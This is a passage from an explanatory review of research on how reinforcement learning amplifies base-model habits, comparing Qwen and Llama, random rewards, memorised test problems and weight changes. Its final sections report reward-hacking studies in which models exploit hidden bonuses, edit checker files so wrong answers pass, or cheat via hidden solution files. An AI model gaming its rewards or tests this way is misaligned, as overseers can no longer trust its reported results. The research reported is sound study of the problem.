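A model's first rewards depend on what it already does, so two models of the same size can get very different results from the same training. The best-documented case is Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Qwen models often improve a lot at mathematics during reinforcement learning, sometimes even when the rewards are random, while Llama models usually improve much less. Some researchers attribute the difference to Qwen's reasoning habits, and others think Qwen had memorised the test problems.

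### Four habits and a number game

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number game Countdown. For example, one way to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and trained for 250 steps using PPO with four rollouts per prompt. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

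The researchers then used a GPT model to look for four habits in the answers: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (splitting the problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and more often even than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which still rarely backtracked. With four answers sampled per prompt, a habit that appears in 1% of answers turns up for only about one prompt in 25.

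Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the habits caused the gap. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Countdown solutions that displayed particular habits, then fine-tuned Llama on them before reinforcement learning. When the solutions included backtracking, Llama then improved about as much as Qwen or more during reinforcement learning. When they contained empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama reached only 30–35%, so longer answers alone were not enough.

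One set of examples displayed the habits but contained only wrong answers. Llama did just as well after training on these as on correct solutions. This makes sense if the examples mainly taught it how to search. A failed attempt can show how to notice a dead end and try something else, and reinforcement learning then rewards the searches that reach the target.

Reinforcement learning strengthened only some of the habits. When the examples contained all four, Llama came to backtrack and verify more, but set fewer subgoals and worked backwards less. Late in training, Qwen stopped checking its results in words and tried one combination after another. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that such habits are necessary for this kind of improvement, but they showed only that adding the habits can close the gap on one game. Their evidence doesn't rule out that a model without the habits could improve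 in some other way.

### Giving Llama the same start

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, controlled the amount of backtracking more precisely. They used a search program to write Countdown solutions with a fixed number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last good step. They fine-tuned models on these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. The current version of the paper adds a model from Qwen3.5, which Alibaba released in February 2026. The table gives the final accuracy on Countdown.

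| Backtracks in each example | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 37.6% | 35.2% |
| 1 | 69.7% | 63.0% | 47.6% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 48.2% | 32.1% |
| 3 | 32.4% | 44.4% | 29.3% |

When both older models started from examples with one backtrack, the gap between them was about 7 points, compared with about 30 in the first experiment. With three backtracks, Llama was ahead. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Cai and colleagues used versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama already trained to follow instructions. Still, the results suggest that much of the original gap came from the models' different starting points. One backtrack also worked best for the newer Qwen3.5, but the researchers did not test a newer Llama, so this result doesn't compare the two families.

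Training on flawless solutions seems to have made Qwen worse. Qwen2.5-3B reached 47.9% on Countdown with reinforcement learning alone, but only 38.9% when it first imitated solutions without backtracking. Similarly, when Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on empty reasoning, it stopped trying habits such as backtracking. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore remove useful habits as well as add them.

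The best amount of backtracking depended on the task. All three main models did best with none on Arc 1D, a set of pattern puzzles. On Sudoku, the Qwen models did best with five backtracks and Llama with ten. The backtracking also had to fit the problem. When Cai and colleagues shuffled the solutions so that each followed the wrong question, the text still contained plenty of it, but reinforcement learning barely worked afterwards.

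All of these examples came from the same puzzles the models later practised. To test something closer to ordinary pretraining, Gandhi and colleagues took mathematical web pages and sorted them by how often the four habits appeared. A larger Qwen model rewrote the pages as questions with reasoning and answers, producing one set of texts rich in the habits and another with few of them, each with 8.3 million tokens. Llama matched Qwen's improvement on Countdown after further pretraining on the first set, but improved little after the second. Qwen's writing style can't explain this difference, because Qwen rewrote both sets.

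*OctoThinker* (2025) found that midtraining could also make Llama respond to reinforcement learning more like Qwen. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this finding as showing that high-quality mathematical text substantially improved Llama both before and after reinforcement learning. Since the Llama models had already improved before reinforcement learning, they may have gained mathematical knowledge as well as useful habits.

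### Rewards that ignore the right answer

If Qwen's advantage comes from what it already does, it might improve even when the reward gives no useful information about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using several different rewards. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, which started at 49.4%.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
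|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards brought almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The random, incorrect and format rewards generally did little for Llama 3 and Olmo 2 or made them worse. The two Olmo 2 models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers.

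The gain from rewarding incorrect answers is easier to explain than the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers are close to the right one, so rewarding them still reinforces mostly sound reasoning. A rollout must also state a clear final answer to receive the reward, so the training partly rewards good formatting. Neither explanation applies to random rewards.

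### Thinking in Python

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing a Python program and then predicting its output token by token, since it had no way to run the code. The model did this in 65% of its answers to MATH-500. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. During training with random rewards, code use eventually rose to more than 95%.

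A switch to code can't account for the whole gain. If every answer had contained code and 60.9% of them had been right, accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from the random reward. The researchers also tested the habit without any training. They made each answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, and accuracy rose by 15 points. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

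In another test, the researchers rewarded answers only if they met the original criterion and contained no Python. The gain from the format reward disappeared, which supports their explanation. But rewarding incorrect answers still improved MATH-500 scores as much as before, though it helped less on harder competition problems. Some other behaviour must have changed in that run. The model may have repeated itself less, which also tends to go with correct answers.

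Using code did not help every Qwen model. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version, used code in 92% of its answers, but was right 40% of the time with code and 62% without. Reinforcement learning improved it mainly by making it use code less, whereas the other Qwen model improved by using code more. On average across the rewards that changed Qwen2.5-7B's approach, 94% of its gain came from answers that switched from code to ordinary language.

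Olmo 2 had a similar weakness. After SFT, its 7B version used code in 98% of its answers and was right less often with code than without. The format reward alone made the model worse, but when Shao and colleagues rewarded only well-formatted answers without code, its score rose by 8.9 points. A reward that ignores correctness can therefore also help a model outside the Qwen family, if it discourages a strategy that works poorly for that model.

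### How can a coin flip favour anything?

GRPO compares each rollout's reward with its group's average, so when rewards are random, about half of the correct answers get a negative advantage. Over many rollouts, the pushes up and down should cancel out, so random rewards probably don't work simply because most of the rewarded answers are correct.

Shao and colleagues think clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move within a batch, breaks this balance. Once a token has become more than 20% likelier than it was when the model wrote the batch, positive advantages stop pushing it up, while negative ones still push it down. The reverse happens once it has become more than 20% less likely. Clipping therefore tends to pull tokens back towards their earlier probabilities.

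For common tokens, the pull is lopsided. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024 and a lower limit of 0.016. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a lower limit of 0.68, but its upper limit would be 1.02, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The pull can therefore raise this token's probability but never lower it, so the token tends to become more common over many batches. A random reward could thus amplify whatever the model already does most. That helps Qwen2.5-Math because its most common approach is also its most accurate, but the same process could just as easily reinforce a bad behaviour in another model.

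When the researchers turned clipping off, code use no longer rose consistently and accuracy did not improve reliably. But runs varied widely, and some improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and found nearly the opposite. In their runs with the same Qwen model, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping can't be causing the gains. That calculation is less convincing than the experiments because it compares the sizes of the two effects but ignores their direction. Over hundreds of steps, large random updates can cancel out while a small but consistent correction accumulates.

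Chen, Li and colleagues argue that random rewards do less damage to strong models because most of those models' rollouts are correct. This may explain why training is more stable for strong models. But the calculation behind it measures how much useful signal is lost when rewards are random, so it doesn't explain why accuracy should rise. They also cite work by Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithms and tests. The current abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, revised in February 2026, still gives clipping as the cause. The dispute remains open, and any single run with random rewards is weak evidence because luck has a large effect on the result.

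Chen, Li and colleagues also found gains from random rewards in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. The starting score again seems low for a DeepSeek model, so the model may have improved partly by finishing more of its answers within the length limit. The researchers accept that base Llama models get worse with random rewards, so the extra training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning probably mattered more than the Llama model underneath.

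### Had Qwen memorised the test?

The results on AIME point to a different explanation, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised some of the answers. Random rewards raised the model's score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after its training data ended, the rewards other than ground truth changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Memorised answers would help only with the older problems, while a useful reasoning habit should help in both years.

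Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. Llama3.1-8B completed only 3.8% exactly and answered 2.4% correctly. One truncated problem read "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B correctly supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and then worked out the answer.

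On the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, released after both models, neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor Llama completed any problem exactly. Qwen answered 2% of the incomplete problems correctly and Llama 1%. This is very strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained many of the MATH-500 problems. It is weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gains from random rewards, because Qwen initially scored only 49.4% on the full problems, so if it had memorised the answers, something was preventing it from producing them.

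To test the cause, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these and tested it on 300 others. The answers often had many decimal places, so the reward depended on how close the model's answer was to the correct one. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on expressions with five steps, and these faded on expressions with ten. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

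Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that random rewards work only by helping Qwen retrieve memorised answers. Their experiment shows that random rewards don't improve mathematics in general, but it can't separate memory from a habit of writing code that appears mainly on familiar kinds of problems. Qwen couldn't have memorised answers to the new problems, but those problems may not have triggered the code habit either. Shao and colleagues had found that Qwen stopped writing code when they retold familiar problems with a different story. Predicting a program's output may also be little help when the whole task is arithmetic.

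### How both explanations can be true

The two explanations overlap, because a model can memorise a solution written in code. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found valid Python in some of Qwen's answers to incomplete problems. They suspect that Qwen's training data included public collections of test problems with detailed solutions. If so, switching to code might help partly because the model learned the answer in that form.

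*Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects newsletter post by a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, suggests that Qwen trained on near-copies of the test problems with different numbers. This would explain why Qwen stays accurate when testers change the numbers. But a model that had seen only altered copies could not reproduce the original numbers in so many problems, so Qwen may well have trained on both the original problems and altered copies.

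*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers more evidence for a mixture. It tracks perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, during training with incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity fell on the correct answers but rose on the text as a whole. For Llama and Olmo 2, it rose on both. This fits the idea that training made it easier for Qwen to recall memorised answers without improving its understanding of the problems.

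On LiveMathBench, whose problems Qwen had not memorised, accuracy rose only slightly. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that it had learned to lay out its answers better or to use abilities it already had. A small part of the gain therefore seems to come from something other than memorisation.

Their account assumes much of what they want to show, because they treat questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorised. They also found one of the largest gains on Minerva, but when Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 60% of each Minerva problem, it completed only one of the 272 exactly. Memorised wording is therefore unlikely to explain a large gain there, though the model could have memorised similar problems.

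Memorisation probably explains a large share of the gains from random rewards on MATH-500, and the code habit and better formatting some of the rest. Memorisation doesn't explain why Qwen also learns more from accurate rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved on the new arithmetic problems too, but unlike Qwen, it never passed the best of 16 attempts by its starting model. Memorised test answers are also unlikely to explain the gap between Qwen and Llama on Countdown, which largely closed when Llama received examples of a different habit.

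### What a family name leaves out

Prompt format alone can produce differences as large as these. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to *Spurious Rewards*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt. Without any training, the prompt produced a gain close to that from 300 steps of random rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower with the official chat format than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without that format.

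A comparison between Qwen and Llama can be unfair even if both get the same prompt, because the prompt may suit one model better. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat its starting model when the starting model gets a few worked examples.

Small differences in training matter too. Shao and colleagues tried to reproduce a method that trains a model on a single problem. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% on MATH-500, while the model released by the method's inventors scored 71.2%. The main known difference was that Shao and colleagues had left out a term that encourages varied answers. If such a detail can shift one model's score by 16 points, we can conclude little about two model families from a similar gap between their scores in separate studies.

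Models in the same family can also have different training histories. Code had opposite effects on the two 7B versions of Qwen2.5, and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning behaved differently from base Llama. Qwen's training data is undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell which part of it produced a given behaviour. Olmo's public data makes such questions easier to investigate, but a result for one version may not apply to the next. For example, Olmo 3's midtraining included written-out reasoning, so it may not respond to a random reward as Olmo 2 did.

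Many studies of reinforcement learning have relied mainly on Qwen. Shao and colleagues tested two methods developed on Qwen, one that trains on a single problem and one that rewards a model for giving the answer it produces most often. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 recommends testing several model families and including a run with random or otherwise uninformative rewards. If the uninformative rewards work nearly as well as the correct ones, the new method probably accounts for little of the improvement.

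Yan and colleagues found the same signs of memorised test problems in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so using a newer model doesn't necessarily avoid memorisation. Most direct comparisons between families still use models from 2024. The same confounds affect claims that one family is more prone to reward hacking than another.

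## What changes inside the network?

Memorised problems and prompt formats can distort any comparison based on a model's answers, so researchers also look inside the network. They can compare the weights (the stored numbers that training adjusts) or the activations (the temporary numbers the network computes as it processes each token). If training mostly reuses what the base model already had, the weights might change little, and the activations behind the trained model's behaviours might already be present in the base model. Several studies have found signs of both, but many of the models they examined had learned to reason through distillation (imitating another model's answers) rather than reinforcement learning.

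### Steering a base model into reasoning

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a base model could reason like one trained to reason, without changing its weights. The team used steering vectors, lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards a behaviour, such as checking a result.

To find the vectors, the researchers collected about 430,000 sentences written by reasoning models, models trained to reason at length before answering. They used a small neural network to sort the sentences into types, such as applying a known formula. Between 10 and 20 types covered the sentences reasonably well. For each type, they searched for a vector that made the base model more likely to continue a text as the reasoning model had. They also trained one general vector on random stretches of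 reasoning to capture overall features, such as writing in the first person.

The base model then generated the answer while the reasoning model processed the same text, and the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add at each point.

The best result came from pairing Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Steering 12% of the tokens raised the base model's MATH500 score from 63.4% to 84.4%, closing 91% of the gap to QwQ's 86.4%. The other four reasoning models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Steering closed 57–58% of the gap for the two largest, but only 3.5% for the one based on Llama 3.1 8B.

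A revised version of the paper, for ICML 2026, adds four models from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen base models. For the pairs trained with reinforcement learning, steering about 5–12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the gap. For a group of mostly distilled models, steering recovered only about 11%. This fits earlier evidence that imitation can teach a small model things it would not find through reinforcement learning on its own rollouts. The 11% is far below the first version's averages, so the estimates seem to depend heavily on the method.

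Venhoff and colleagues conclude that base models can already carry out the steps of reasoning, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to use each one. Their control experiments only partly support the claim about timing. In the QwQ pair, the general vector alone raised the score from 63.4% to 76.8%, and adding the specific vectors in random order brought it to 77.8%. Choosing the right type of step at the right moment therefore accounts for less than a third of the 21-point gain.

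The reasoning model affected the choice of tokens as well as the timing. The researchers tried each vector at several strengths and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. The reasoning model could therefore influence about 120 tokens in a 1,000-token answer, and a few well-chosen tokens can determine whether a solution succeeds.

The experiment also used a test that could hardly have revealed a new skill. Yue and colleagues had found that even the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B could solve nearly all of MATH500 when given enough tries. The base model could therefore probably already solve these problems occasionally, and steering made it do so more reliably. This is good evidence of amplification on such problems.

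### A direction that works in only one model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of backtracking. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by running both on the same reasoning texts, which the distilled model had generated. GPT-4o marked where the reasoning changed course.

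For each model, the researchers averaged the activations 8 to 13 tokens before each change of course, then subtracted the average over the texts as a whole to get a direction in activation space. The two models' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model's activations made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The distilled model's own direction had about as strong an effect. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction did not directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract.

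Ward and colleagues see this as evidence that training repurposed something the base model already represented. That is reasonable, but the distilled model must also have learned to respond to this activity in a way the base model did not. Pretraining supplied part of what backtracking requires, and imitation apparently added or strengthened the connection that uses it. The steering experiment on mathematics also suggests this, because it recovered only 3.5% of the gap for this same pair of Llama models.

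It's unclear what the direction represents. It often appears where no backtracking follows, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. Even random noise made the distilled model write "wait" somewhat more often. The researchers describe their result, which is based on a single distilled model, as an existence proof. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces backtracking in the same way.

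### One dominant component

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied models trained with reinforcement learning itself. A network stores most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. For each matrix, the researchers subtracted the weights before training from those after it, and split the difference Δ*W* into simple components:

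Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one pattern in the matrix's input (*v*) by adding one pattern to its output (*u*), with strength σ. The researchers kept only the strongest component of each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the base model. On average, the resulting models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy.

The paper describes this as recovering over 99% of the gain, but its measure is the ratio of the two accuracies. If training raised a model's accuracy from 50% to 80%, then 99% of the final accuracy would be 79.2%, or about 97% of the gain, which would still be striking.

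Changing only one component per matrix still involves about 3 million numbers across an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one run, the strongest component made up only 19% of the size of the whole change, so the researchers had to enlarge it about fivefold. Other strong components also improved reasoning by themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a strong change in one direction per matrix is enough to improve reasoning, but it doesn't show that the rest of the change had no effect.

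The dominant component also developed predictably. Cai, Cao and colleagues fitted a straight line relating its output pattern to the model's accuracy at successive points in training, with an average *R*² of 0.914, where 1 is a perfect fit. They used the first 40% of a run on Qwen3-8B to predict where the component would end up. The predicted model averaged 53.3% on six tests, compared with 53.4% after the full run and 46.3% at the point where the prediction began. With two other algorithms, the predicted models fell about 2 points short.

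One might expect steady movement in one direction if training strengthens an existing tendency. But the runs in the paper improved fairly gradually, with nothing like the sudden jump in the DELTA run, so it is unclear whether such a jump would be equally predictable.

Imitation gave very different results. With only the enlarged dominant component, a distilled model kept 1.5% of its accuracy on MATH-500, and a model trained with ordinary SFT kept 2.5%. The distilled model's base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scores about 50% before distillation, so the enlarged component must have damaged it. Imitation evidently changes the weights in a more complicated way, but these scores don't measure how much new ability it adds.

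### How many weights change?

Reinforcement learning also appears to leave most weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that between 68.5% and 96% of weights stayed effectively the same, compared with 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was 86%, but its base model has 671 billion parameters, so about 94 billion weights still changed.

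Rounding explains much of this pattern. Developers usually run these models in a number format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight of 0.02 must shift by roughly 0.00008 before its stored value changes. A typical reinforcement learning step shifts it by about 0.000003, so it may take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that each training step pushed about 99% of weights up or down, but about 99% looked unchanged after rounding. They cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which this pattern disappeared when training used a more precise format throughout.

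Longer runs also tend to change more weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a check better suited to bfloat16 and found that between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning. The two long ProRL runs left the smallest share of weights unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise reports that more weights change as training continues. The small changes in many academic studies may therefore be partly due to short runs.

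Rounding alone does not explain which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that began from the same model but used different data and algorithms. When they compared pairs of runs in one part of the network, 55–60% of the weights that changed in either run changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. The starting model therefore seems to influence which weights training changes, as well as which behaviours it reinforces.

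### Why a small change can still produce a new skill

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the smallest successful change so far. They froze a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed instructions and trained 13 numbers that adjusted how it combined its existing weights. Training these numbers with reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on school word problems from 76% to 91%, while training them with supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83%.

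The researchers attribute the difference to how much information each method provides. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per rollout. Their run used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes through the set, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. A worked solution contains much more information, but much of it concerns wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. SFT trains the model on all of it, while reinforcement learning can focus training on whatever affects the reward.

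Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as a short phrase. That is too little to hold a method for solving word problems, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. Part of the gain may be formatting, because the paper also lists a score of 88.2% for the same model before this training, measured in another group's test set-up. But on a wider set of mathematics tests, including competition problems, training 13 numbers still produced about two thirds of the gain from training every weight.

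A change this small can still have large consequences. A simple adjustment that made every step of a long chain more reliable could produce a solution that no feasible amount of sampling would have found before. The size of the change in the weights therefore doesn't show how rare the resulting behaviour used to be.

In one experiment on the dominant component, Cai, Cao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by having it play a simplified form of poker against itself. Its win rate against a Google model rose from 3% early in training to 65% at the end, and the dominant component alone gave 62%. The model clearly became able to win, although its early losses may be partly due to invalid moves rather than bad play.

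A large change is equally hard to interpret. SFT alters most of a model's weights, but some of that change may only teach it a new style or answer format.

### What would show that something is new?

To find a new skill inside a network, researchers would have to identify the components that carry it out, show that disabling them removes the skill, and show that the starting model had nothing equivalent. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) attempted part of this by studying attention heads, which pass information between tokens. They trained a small Qwen mathematics model with SFT and, separately, with GRPO, and tracked which heads were active in its reasoning.

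SFT brought many additional attention heads into use, and most stayed active. GRPO added only a few at a time, and these came and went as the reward fluctuated. Park, Jeong and Kang conclude that GRPO mostly makes better use of existing pathways.

Their tests of whether the newly active heads matter are less convincing. Disabling some of these heads in a small distilled model lowered its 2024 AIME score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Disabling such heads in a larger distilled model raised its score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The newly active heads also existed before training, and may already have done the same job on other kinds of text.

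A stronger test would use a model with known pretraining data and a task that it fails in thousands of tries, then compare the network before and after it learns the task. Programming in DELTA's invented language would be a good task. If researchers could produce the skill by steering the starting model, without using the trained one, that would be strong evidence of reuse. If they could produce it only by copying over some of the trained weights, that would favour a new mechanism, although failing to find a steering vector wouldn't prove that none exists.

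## Does reward hacking grow from habits the model already has?

Reward hacking gives researchers an unusually direct way to study amplification. They can leave a known flaw in the scoring, count how often a model exploits it before training, and track how that rate changes during training. In most of these experiments, the hacks grew from something the model already did occasionally or had learned about beforehand. The starting rate mattered, but so did the difficulty of the real task and the model's earlier training.

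### A secret reward for one word

The simplest experiment is in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The company asked Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small Meta model, for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded it for using one word. The prompt never mentioned the word, so the model could discover the reward only by happening to use the word. Each run lasted 100 steps.

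| Rewarded word | Share of outputs before training | Steps until half of outputs contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Rarer words took longer, and the delay grew more steeply at low starting rates. A fivefold drop in the starting rate, from 7.81% to 1.56%, added 7 steps, and another fivefold drop, to 0.31%, added 27. This growth falls between that of the softmax model of fixed behaviours, where each fivefold drop would make the wait more than four times as long, and that of the natural gradient, where each would add about the same number of steps.

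The lowest rates are very uncertain, though. All the percentages are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers checked 640 outputs and found "Tuesday" in just one. The word's true rate could easily have been several times higher or lower.

Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to be exploited, but its experiment covers only a narrow range of starting rates. With 128 rollouts per step, "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times in a run even if training had never made it more common. A word that the model uses once in a million outputs would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in a run of that length. In one run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a model gave only five responses of the exploitable kinds in 76,800 samples, and hacking never became common. Prime Intellect's experiment does show that a check of several hundred outputs can easily miss a behaviour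 that becomes common within 100 steps.

A habit can also spread sooner than an equally rare one if it tends to appear in good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with an AI judge that gave a bonus for habits such as self-praise. Hacking emerged in six of eight combinations of habit and task, and they suspect that the habit was too rare in the other two. In two of the six, the odds of the habit appearing were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, and hacking began after about 470 steps. Where the odds were roughly equal, it began after 68 and 116 steps. Six runs are few, but the pattern makes sense because rewarding good answers also reinforces any habit that appears in them.

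OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a similar case, in which the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI removed a reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned these creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did.

### When the real task is too easy or too hard

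The forest story had no requirements to compete with the hidden reward. In another set of runs, Prime Intellect asked for a short text with up to nine requirements, such as using no commas. The reward combined a score for these requirements with a hidden bonus for the word "silver". The researchers varied only how they scored the task.

| What the task score measured | Task score during training | Steps until half of outputs contained "silver" |
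|---|---|---|
| Whether the text met all nine requirements | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Whether it met the easiest requirement | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Whether it met at least one requirement | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| The average over all nine | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| The average over seven | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the task was nearly impossible and slowest when the model could steadily improve at it. Very easy tasks also led to faster hacking than moderately difficult ones.

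The way GRPO compares rollouts can explain this. If all sixteen rollouts in a group get the same task score, only the hidden word distinguishes them. A lone rollout that contains it then gets an advantage of about +3.9, however small the bonus. If the task scores instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, a bonus of 0.1 gives a rollout an average advantage of only about 0.5, and differences in text quality have more influence on the update. In Geodesic's simulations, hacks similarly started to spread once failures at the real task had almost disappeared.

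Small differences in the number of steps mean little, because what appears to be the same set-up took 58 steps in this experiment and 64 in another. The gap between 38 and 77 is harder to attribute to chance.

Two attempts to discourage the hack made it spread faster. One added a rule against words containing the letter "v", which "silver" breaks. This made the task harder, so the model had less to gain from working on it. The other told the model not to write about metals. "Silver" then appeared in half of outputs after 41 steps instead of 64, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also hacked sooner with this instruction than without it. The researchers suggest that mentioning metals made "silver" already more likely before training, and that small models give too little weight to the words "do not".

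Difficulty also affects hacking in much larger models. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five recent models play games such as Wordle, with a hidden solution file and a bug that they could exploit. The models generally cheated more as the games became harder. This supports the finding about hard tasks but not the one about easy tasks, since the models usually cheated least in the easiest games. The easy-task finding can still hold, because Roth and colleagues did no training. A model that can win easily gains little by cheating, but if it is still being trained, its honest wins no longer teach it anything, and a hidden bonus can determine what it learns.

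Prime Intellect sells training services, and it used the post to launch a programme of free runs and prizes for people who study reward hacking on its platform. It therefore has a commercial interest in presenting such experiments as cheap and informative. However, it has released the environment and says a run costs less than a dollar, so other researchers can easily check the results.

### A few cheats in the fine-tuning data

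Writing "silver" takes no special skill, but a real hack requires the model to notice a flaw and exploit it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies such hacks in a version of the Countdown number game. The model receives one file containing the problem and another containing the program that checks the answer. It can solve the problem honestly, or it can edit either file to make a wrong answer pass. The reward depends only on whether the checker reports success. The researchers also test each answer against the original problem, so they know which successes are hacks.

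In the first experiment, eight models from the Qwen and Llama families were trained with GRPO alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The others got better at the real task.

Khalifa and colleagues then collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini to use as SFT examples. The model occasionally cheated when it could not find an honest answer. The researchers kept every solution that passed the checker, a common way to filter such data, and about 190 (1.2%) of the remaining 15,599 examples were cheats.

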